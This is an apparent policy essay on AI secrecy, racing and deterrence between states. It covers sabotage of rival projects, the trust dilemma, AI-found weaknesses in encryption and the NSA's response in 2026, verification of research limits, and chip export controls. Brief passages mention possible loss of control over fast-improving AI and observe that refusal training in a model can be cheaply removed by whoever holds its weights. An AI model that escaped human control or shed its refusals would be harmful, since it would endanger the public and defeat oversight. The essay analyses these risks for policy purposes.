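**Delay.** Abecassis also argues that sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. Developers track training closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued more slowly.

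But if rivals are close behind, a delay may be all they need. Harris and Harris's interviewees expected a cheap attack on a data center to cause a delay of at least six months. In the model's starting case, a six-month delay would cut the holder's chance from 67% to 50%, and a seven-month delay would cut it to zero because rivals would get there first. If both sides are delayed equally, the order doesn't change. Sabotage is therefore better suited to stopping one state from having superintelligence alone than to stopping anyone from having it.

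Wildeford and Delaney suspect that rivals might be afraid to strike. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data center would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments now treat training a large AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous, and MAIM could work only if that changed.

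### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence count against racing. The assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

This creates a dilemma for the feasibility question. If rivals can spy on the project, they can keep pace with it, and the state running it ends up paying for its adversaries' research. If they can't, they may use force, since they would have no other way to avoid being at that state's mercy. Tight security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

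According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid a significant risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals have not realized what superintelligence would mean.
- It can mislead them about how far its project has got.
- They think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves.

They reject the hope that rivals will be unaware, because the United States would then have no reason to race. This reasoning applies only to a state that races out of fear. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake would welcome unaware rivals. Chinese leaders may also be less alarmed than the argument requires. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

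Deception looks harder. A project on this scale would leave signs in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. IAPS expects that American labs won't have good enough security to stop China from tracking their technical progress. Still, a rival could know that a project exists without knowing how good its latest system is. For example, a satellite photograph of a data center shows little about the models running inside.

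The remaining condition, a race that both sides think they can win, is the closest to the situation in 2026. If China is months behind, it can reasonably hope to catch up. Katzke and Futerman are not reassured by this, because a close race leaves no spare time for safety work. And if the small gap is one reason nobody has attacked, a nonproliferation policy that widened it would weaken that reason.

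They add that the conditions for a decisive advantage would endanger the holder too. If AI improved gradually, rivals could copy it or intervene, so a decisive lead probably requires very rapid improvement. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If people did keep control, the few who had it would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, which would make a coup far easier.

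For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

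Most of this depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need a 50% chance that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they think a lone racer would face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the United States could win and stay free, would choose a much higher one. The game makes clear that they disagree about this payoff, but it can't show who is right.

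It is uncertain whether a rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Citing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Burdette and Demelash, they also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival could see that the other side's AI systems were improving themselves very fast.

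There is little other evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly got into direct military conflict, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war. A deliberate strike on a data center seems unlikely while the lead is only months long and nobody can show that it is decisive. The danger would rise if someone could show that the lead was decisive, even if it were still only months long.

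### A secret capability can't threaten anyone

Even if the holder keeps its secret, finishes conversion, and isn't attacked, it still has to get its rivals to give way, and they won't do that for a capability they don't know about.

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied this problem in older military technology in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017). They distinguish ordinary weapons from "clandestine capabilities". A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a clandestine capability relies on a weakness that the enemy could fix, so it may stop working entirely once the enemy finds out. A state can keep such a capability hidden, but then it can't use it as a threat. It can claim to have the capability without giving proof, but rivals may think it is bluffing. Or it can demonstrate the capability, but rivals will then start to fix the weakness.

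Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when the rival would struggle to respond. Long set out the possible combinations in an interview for International Security (2021):

| | The rival can fix the weakness quickly | The rival would need years to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The holder has nothing else that does the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
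| The holder has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

The US Navy's tracking of Soviet missile submarines changed position in this table between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at it, had few other ways to get the same warning of a major war, and thought the Soviets could easily respond, so it kept the tracking secret. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American sailor, revealed the secret to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay in protected waters near home. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of its ability. It now believed the Soviets would find it very hard to build quieter submarines, so American admirals talked about the tracking in public to persuade Moscow that it could not afford to compete.

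An alleged American program called Canopy Wing was a much stronger candidate for secrecy. According to East German intelligence sources, it used electronic warfare to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The weaknesses it exploited were probably fairly easy for the Soviets to fix, so the United States had good reason to keep the program secret.

AI-assisted hacking is probably the fastest way to turn a lead in AI into power. It resembles Canopy Wing because a rival can often fix a software flaw with a few lines of code. A holder that proved it could get into China's command network would probably lose that way in. AI might weaken the dilemma if a model found new flaws faster than China could repair them, because the holder could then reveal one and keep the others secret. But the holder would still have shown China that such a model was possible,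 which might speed up rediscovery.

Deception can partly avoid this problem. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them misleading information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter stealth. An AI company does something similar, though without lying, when it describes what a model can do but not how it trained the model.

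Long thinks that revealing a capability during a crisis is of limited use unless the state can make its gains permanent. Otherwise, a rival might back down, repair its weaknesses, and return to the dispute two years later. He sees more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when doing so can influence what a rival builds.

This is a problem for premise 2, because a decisive advantage has to last. A capability that works only while hidden could make a surprise attack succeed, but it can't support a lasting threat. To stay dominant, the holder needs something that still works after its rivals have seen it, such as a much larger industrial base or a missile defense they can't overwhelm, and these are also the hardest things to build in secret.

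Secrecy can also hinder work within the holder's own government. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants don't have clearance for all the relevant programs, so some capabilities appear as what one American war-gamer called "magic pixie dust", which players must trust to work. Officers who know a weapon only in that form will not be ready to plan around it, and conversion will take longer.

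### Can the holder reassure its rivals?

A capability that is more useful for surprise than for threats gives rivals a particular reason to be afraid. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could calm that fear with a strategy they call restraint. The United States would commit to not threatening its adversaries' survival, even if AI made this easy, and would try to convince them of this commitment. They present the strategy as a way to protect the United States from preventive war rather than as a favor to its adversaries.

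Promises of this kind face two special problems. One is that power may shift. A penalty that would deter the United States today might look trivial to a United States that no longer depended on anyone else. The other is that intentions may change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest consider several ways to make a promise more believable:

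| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make it costly to break the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would remember | A dominant state might not care about its reputation. |
| Pay a cost now, or a series of later costs, whatever happens | Giving up resources | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid being attacked before it was ready. |
| Pay a deposit that the state recovers if it keeps its word | Assets held in escrow | The deposit might have to be enormous. |
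| Make domination impossible | AI systems that refuse to help with it | Nobody can yet build such systems reliably or prove that they work. |

States commonly show that they are serious by making a sacrifice that they bear regardless of what happens. This works when a sincere state is willing to give up more than an insincere one. It fails here because a state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has the most to gain from keeping them calm until it can, so its rivals learn nothing from its offer to make the sacrifice.

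Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals will not trust any assurance, and that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest agree that reassurance would probably fail if adversaries were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. But real adversaries would be unsure. Suppose China's leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States is on track for it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy their rule. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance that the United States gains the advantage and uses it to destroy their rule. A promise that halved only the last figure would cut that to 5%. That might be enough to keep China from starting a war that could turn nuclear, even though its leaders would still not trust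 Washington.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, such as regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

The hard part of reassuring China is proof, which conflicts directly with secrecy. To rule out a hidden threat, China would need to know that the American systems it has heard of can't or won't help to destroy it, and that there are no others. Checking for hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States, and checking the known ones would mean examining models whose methods the United States wants to protect. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman,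 who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that inspectors could check a ban on superintelligence without learning much else, because the data centers would be large enough to see from space and a state could keep its military computing elsewhere. That seems right for inspections that count and locate chips, which a state could allow without revealing its training methods. Such inspections would not help much with checking what a model can or would do. Even if Chinese inspectors tested an American model and found that it refused to help with an attack, anyone who had the weights could cheaply undo the training that made it refuse.

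## Should AI-found weaknesses in encryption be kept secret?

During 2026, AI models at American companies found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the US government had to decide how much of that knowledge to keep secret. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps keep hackers out of cars and power grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

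Public-key cryptography lets a browser open a secure connection to a shop it has never contacted, without already sharing a key with it. Similar mathematics makes possible digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. The two most common public-key systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) warns that AI might find one.

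A large enough quantum computer could break both systems. To prepare for that, in 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that governments have set deadlines for the switch that run to 2035. So a replacement already existed when AI models began to find weaknesses in the older systems.

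### HAWK

HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a weakness in it, working largely on its own for about 60 hours. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, puts the computing cost at around $100,000. The weakness reduced the number of operations needed to find a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 to about 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme in July.

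Nobody had a good reason to keep the weakness in HAWK secret. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it affected no systems in use, so publishing it exposed no one and saved future users from relying on HAWK. Outsiders could also check the result easily. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that Anthropic could send out the code and let anyone see that it recovered keys.

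In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also argued that AI had become good at finding such weaknesses at the best possible moment, because the world was moving to new algorithms.

### What the government and the labs disclosed

The next discoveries were harder to handle because they affected encryption that people already use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough compute, but they had not done so. The talks had gone on since the summer, and the secret was kept for months.

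On December 2 the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight large technology companies endorsed the advice.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Three days later Reuters added details from two unnamed sources, in a story that ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google had paused as well, and Anthropic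 had been in a holding pattern since October. The NSA was also considering three rules:

- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The agency would get a first look at any significant finding.
- Companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses with commercial models.

On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Some kind of request still seems likely, since several news organizations reported one from their own sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle such work. But the public evidence doesn't settle whether the companies received a voluntary request or an order, which are very different.

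In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They were also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

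They did not name the affected algorithms or mention a pause. They also declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far ahead of their rivals they were.

### How long could the details stay secret?

At least two companies found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other, and a third was making similar progress. It is unclear whether they found the same weaknesses, but it would not be surprising if they did, since OpenAI and Anthropic had also separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October.

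Chinese labs would probably need longer. Suppose the American discoveries date from around August 2026, which is a guess based on the timing of the talks. If Chinese models are four to ten months behind, Chinese labs could reach the same point between December 2026 and June 2027. They might take longer if the work needed unusual expertise or a lot of compute, or get there sooner by stealing the findings. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared such theft. A mathematical result can fit in a short document, and the leading labs' security is probably not good enough to stop a determined Chinese operation.

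The official warning also gives rivals a clue. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some that websites commonly use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one cryptographer used the guidance to infer which family of algorithms the discovery affected. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that officials had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Foreign intelligence agencies can read all of this, but the government could hardly tell people to replace an algorithm without identifying it.

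A lack of publications can also be a clue to secret research. In October Birch noticed that OpenAI had released a list of 376 mathematical papers, none of them on cryptography. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

Earlier secrets in cryptography lasted for years. At GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, James Ellis worked out that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks then found a system essentially the same as RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. American academics independently made all three discoveries, and GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. Researchers at IBM and the NSA kept secret a general way of attacking ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis,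 until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir in Israel found it themselves.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| A system like RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years |

For AI discoveries, these gaps will probably be shorter. In the early 1970s very few people outside governments and IBM studied ciphers, so the spy agencies had little competition. Today many academics study them, and many organizations could afford to have a model search for weaknesses. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 already roughly matches Mythos Preview in hacking. If it is also comparable in mathematics, anyone with enough chips can now attempt a search like the one that found the weakness in HAWK.

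### Reading others' messages or protecting your own

A state that knows of a weakness in encryption can use it to read other states' messages, or it can have everyone repair their systems. It can't do much of both for long, because the repair also protects its rivals. American banks use much of the same mathematics as foreign ministries, and China's own public-key standard, SM2, also uses elliptic curves. Browsers and websites around the world have to support the same algorithms, so the United States couldn't quietly repair only the American part of the internet.

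Britain's codebreakers had an easier choice in the Second World War. They could keep the weakness in Germany's cipher machine secret because British forces used different machines.

Once a website and its visitors switch to a new algorithm, a weakness in the old one no longer helps anyone read their new messages. Forged signatures also stop working once computers no longer accept the old kind of signature. But a spy agency that recorded messages before the switch may still be able to read them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December 2 advisory in which the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. American agencies presumably do the same. The secret therefore keeps some value after the switch, but it loses value as the recorded messages become out of date.

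Delaying the repair would gain the United States less than it might seem. Suppose switching to new encryption takes three years and a rival needs eight months to find the weakness. If the United States starts at once, some of its systems will be vulnerable for 28 months after the rival finds the weakness. If it waits eight months, they will be vulnerable for 36. Other countries also need years to switch, so American spies could read much of their traffic during the first eight months either way.

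A good counterargument is that a rival could switch its most important systems within weeks of a warning, and those are the ones the NSA most wants to read. But armed forces often protect their most sensitive networks with hand-delivered keys, so a weakness in public-key cryptography might not reveal those messages anyway. The United States also wouldn't know when its eight months were up, since a rival that found the weakness could use it without telling anyone.

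The NSA took a similar risk with a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it reportedly kept secret for more than five years. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. North Korean and Russian hackers used the flaw in two attacks that year, which disrupted British hospitals and cost companies billions of dollars.

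Keeping these weaknesses secret would not give a state a decisive advantage. Reading a rival's messages could help greatly in a negotiation or a conventional war, but it would not destroy the rival's missiles. The advantage would be closer to decisive if the weaknesses also let the state forge orders or break into command networks, but nobody has shown publicly that the new findings allow that.

### Repairing a system without explaining why

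A government can protect its own people from a weakness in encryption without disclosing it. IBM did this with differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique, when it designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Its engineers made the cipher resistant to the technique but didn't explain the design. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because an explanation would have revealed the technique and weakened America's advantage in cryptography.

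When Biham and Shamir published their work, DES turned out to resist the technique well, while some ciphers whose designers had not known about it resisted it poorly. DES users were therefore protected even though the United States kept the technique secret for about 16 years.

Under the policy of December 2026, officials also told people to change their encryption and withheld the details. But IBM only had to alter a design before anyone used it, whereas the NSA has to persuade millions of organizations to replace something that appears to work, which requires their trust. The silence about DES led many cryptographers to suspect that the NSA had planted a weakness in it, and the agency had pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possibility. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community still regards the NSA as a malicious actor. He also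 worries that without solid information people will panic and upgrade too fast, which could take important systems offline.

Even so, withholding the details for a few months seems right. Publishing them would give an attack to everyone who couldn't find it alone, including criminals, before most organizations had time to switch. The case for withholding gets weaker each month, as more systems switch and more rivals become able to find the weaknesses themselves. In the meantime, NIST could name the affected standards, since rivals can probably guess them already and owners of ordinary systems need to know what to replace first.

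### Should the labs stop looking?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts withholding dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research that produces them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She agrees that researchers should disclose such findings carefully, because defenders need time to assess and respond to them. But she argues that slowing the research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few labs. She also thinks encryption becomes trusted by surviving attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

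The best reason for a pause is that China can't steal a discovery that nobody has made. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese researchers would find a certain weakness on their own in ten months. If American labs find it now, there might be a 50% chance that spies steal it after four months. China would then have it after seven months on average, and American defenders would have had that time to prepare. If the American labs pause, China gets it three months later on average, but the defenders get no specific warning.

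A pause looks better if Chinese labs would need many years without theft, or if defenders could do nothing with the warning. Neither seems true of encryption in 2026. But defenders have already had a general warning, so further discoveries about RSA might not change what they do. Discoveries about the post-quantum standards could matter much more, because the world is about to depend on them and it is better to learn of weaknesses before everyone has switched. On November 30 Anthropic published research on the kind of mathematics behind some of those standards. Goldwasser judged that using this research against today's systems would take an astronomically large quantum computer.

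The reported pause also has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead, but this overstates the damage, because Anthropic's models kept improving during the pause and should work faster when the research resumes. The other source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

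Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones couldn't.

The United States has tried something like this before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by such a key in about eight days by trying possible keys on a network of computers. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. MIT Press later printed its source code as a book, because the rules did not cover books. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000. In 2015 researchers found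 that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which put their American visitors at risk too.

Geo News reported that the clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since those controls. It would be easier to enforce than they were. In the 1990s any good programmer could write strong encryption, but in 2026 only a few companies have models that can find weaknesses of this kind. The most advanced of these companies are American, and the NSA can reach nearly all of the few with some phone calls. This advantage will last only until Chinese labs have comparable models, which could happen within months.

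A small team with tight access, which the NSA reportedly asked for, is easier to justify than a complete stop. Few people would know the details, but the United States could still learn what its rivals may soon learn. The team would need enough outside cryptographers to check the work, even if some are not American.

### How far this applies to other AI secrets

The participants kept the secret better than one would expect from past AI leaks. Three competing companies and several government bodies knew that something important had happened, yet the public heard little about it for months, and the details had not come out by early December. Sensitive AI knowledge can therefore stay secret for a while, even without a national project or guarded compounds. Part of the secret came out mostly because the government needed to warn people.

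An encryption weakness is probably harder to keep from rivals than a training method, though. A spy who steals a training method still has to train a model with it, while using a stolen attack on a cipher may take little more than computers. Rivals can also easily confirm that the attack works, as Green pointed out about HAWK, and they know where to look because the problems are famous.

The United States also has an unusual reason to disclose a weakness in RSA, because the weakness threatens American systems as much as anyone else's until people repair it. By contrast, if OpenAI keeps a better training method secret, American computers are no less safe, and publishing the method would mainly help competitors. Goldwasser's case for open testing is therefore much weaker for training methods. It applies best to software flaws, where Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos Preview and gave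 defenders access first.

Replacement encryption algorithms were also ready before the weaknesses appeared. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the episode made agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, the real measure of readiness. Few other dangerous AI capabilities have a remedy that organizations can install. Without one, defenders could do much less with a few months of secrecy.

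## Which policies follow from which answers?

A government that thinks it can keep AI knowledge secret, and that doing so would give it a decisive advantage, should act very differently from one that doubts either claim. Writers already recommend a policy for each combination of answers, but few say which answers their policy depends on.

| Can the state keep the knowledge? | Would holding it alone be decisive? | Policy |
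|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Secure the labs and race |
| No | Yes | Agree on limits that each side can check, or deter rivals |
| Yes | No | Guard a few valuable secrets and leave the rest open |
| No | No | Share research, put AI to use quickly and prepare for misuse |

### Securing the labs and racing

Aschenbrenner makes the best case for racing, because he argues both that AI knowledge can be kept secret and that keeping it would give a state a decisive advantage, and he accepts the policies that follow. If an American lab trains a stronger model before it can protect that model, the United States may end up paying for a Chinese capability. A government that accepts his argument should therefore fund security first, unless the delay would let a rival finish sooner.

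Such a government would also use the law to keep companies from exposing their weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, tried this in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. An export control can stop a company from copying its best model to a poorly guarded data center abroad, though it doesn't stop a thief. The government never enforced the framework, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government abolished the control on weights in November 2026. But the Trump administration limited who could use some models that year, restricting foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

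Katzke and Futerman make the most serious objection to racing. If a rival also thinks the technology is decisive and finds no way to steal it, the rival may attack before the leading state finishes developing it.

### Limiting research and checking that everyone complies

If the knowledge would be decisive but nobody can keep it secret, a race ends with several states holding the same dangerous technology. A government could try to prevent that by threatening to sabotage rival projects, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or by agreeing with its rivals that none of them will build it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works out how states could check such an agreement. Scher worries that superintelligence would endanger everyone, no matter who built it, but governments that fear domination by a rival would need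 the same checks.

The agreement would limit research as well as chips, because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. But research is hard to police, because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developing about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

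The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. Scher puts most faith in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. The US securities regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy the scheme. At known labs, software could read the code and report only violations, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Inspectors could also review the methods that developers use on large clusters. A hidden team might discover a better method on a few chips, but training a leading model with it would require either a monitored cluster, where inspectors would see the method, or a large secret one.

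Scher also considers having labs lock up the methods and data they already have, so that a secret project would have to start from what open researchers know, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Some governments may already have stolen newer methods, but those methods will go out of date, and those governments could guard them from everyone else.

How long this would delay a secret project depends on how much effort goes into the project. Scher guesses, very tentatively, that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose the locked-up methods represent eight months of work at the old pace. If progress fell in line with effort, outsiders would need at least 80 months to rediscover them. That might be true of scattered researchers who fear prison, but a government that put hundreds of scientists on a hidden project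 could do it much faster. However well other governments secured their own labs, they would still need informants, spies and inspectors to learn how far the hidden project had got.

Hidden data centers are the biggest problem for this policy, as Scher acknowledges. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a cheating state needs only chips and electricity, and has fewer scientists who might talk. A state that expects a secret project to bring it dominance will also accept a high risk of getting caught. And states might not use their inspection powers. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member state, but none has done so.

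### Guarding a few secrets

If AI secrets can be kept but would not give a state a decisive advantage, the state has no reason to impose secrecy on its whole AI industry. The 1982 Corson panel still makes the best case for leaving most research open and restricting only what meets strict criteria. In AI today, the government would probably help labs protect their weights and a few training methods with large effects, and leave companies to protect their other secrets.

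A rough calculation can help decide which security measures are worthwhile. If a rule slows a lab's research by 10% for 20 months, the lab loses about two months of progress. The rule is then worthwhile only if it delays rivals' access to the knowledge by more than two months. A rule that keeps weights off laptops would probably pass this test because it hardly slows anyone, but a ban on discussing methods with other teams might not.

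Governments find it hard to stay selective about what they keep secret, because an official who releases something harmful may lose their career, while nobody is blamed for research that never happened. Labs also can't always tell beforehand which findings will matter. A selective policy would probably have allowed Google's researchers to publish the transformer in 2017, five years before the public saw its value in ChatGPT.

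### Openness, adoption and resilience

When a secret would neither last nor bring dominance, a state gains more by using AI well than by hiding it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn take a similar position in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They want governments to put less effort into stopping the spread of AI and more into common standards for using it safely, modeled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These standards would also help armies and companies trust the systems they buy, which matters if Horowitz and Ding are right that power goes to the countries that adopt a technology best.

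Openness also gives criminals capable models, so it requires defenses that work no matter who has the models. Kapoor and Narayanan call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that the early internet brought worms that caused billions of dollars in damage, and that teenagers took down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at patching, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar work for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

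Supporters of resilience admit that governments have been bad at building it. Legislatures have to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. A reader could fairly conclude that a plan that depends on better government is a weak substitute for a restriction available now.

An even bigger problem with openness is that nobody can reverse it. A government can release a secret model later, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. If it releases a model and has misjudged either question, it will find out too late. So even a government that expects both answers to be no has a reason to let the most capable models stay private for a while.

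### Chips as a substitute for secrecy

A state that doubts it can keep AI knowledge secret might control chip exports instead, because a rival can copy a file or remember a method but can't copy a chip. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Since 2019, American pressure has stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China. The United States added broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later.

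These controls had a large gap. BIS had concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia and use them over the internet.

BIS (2026) moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800,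 so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several linked sites.

The rule also requires licenses for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

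The limit of 760 H100s is about 95 times the computing power that half of the methods in Scher's example needed, so Chinese researchers can still rent enough to invent methods. The rule is aimed at the large training runs that turn those methods into a leading model.

### Do chip controls work?

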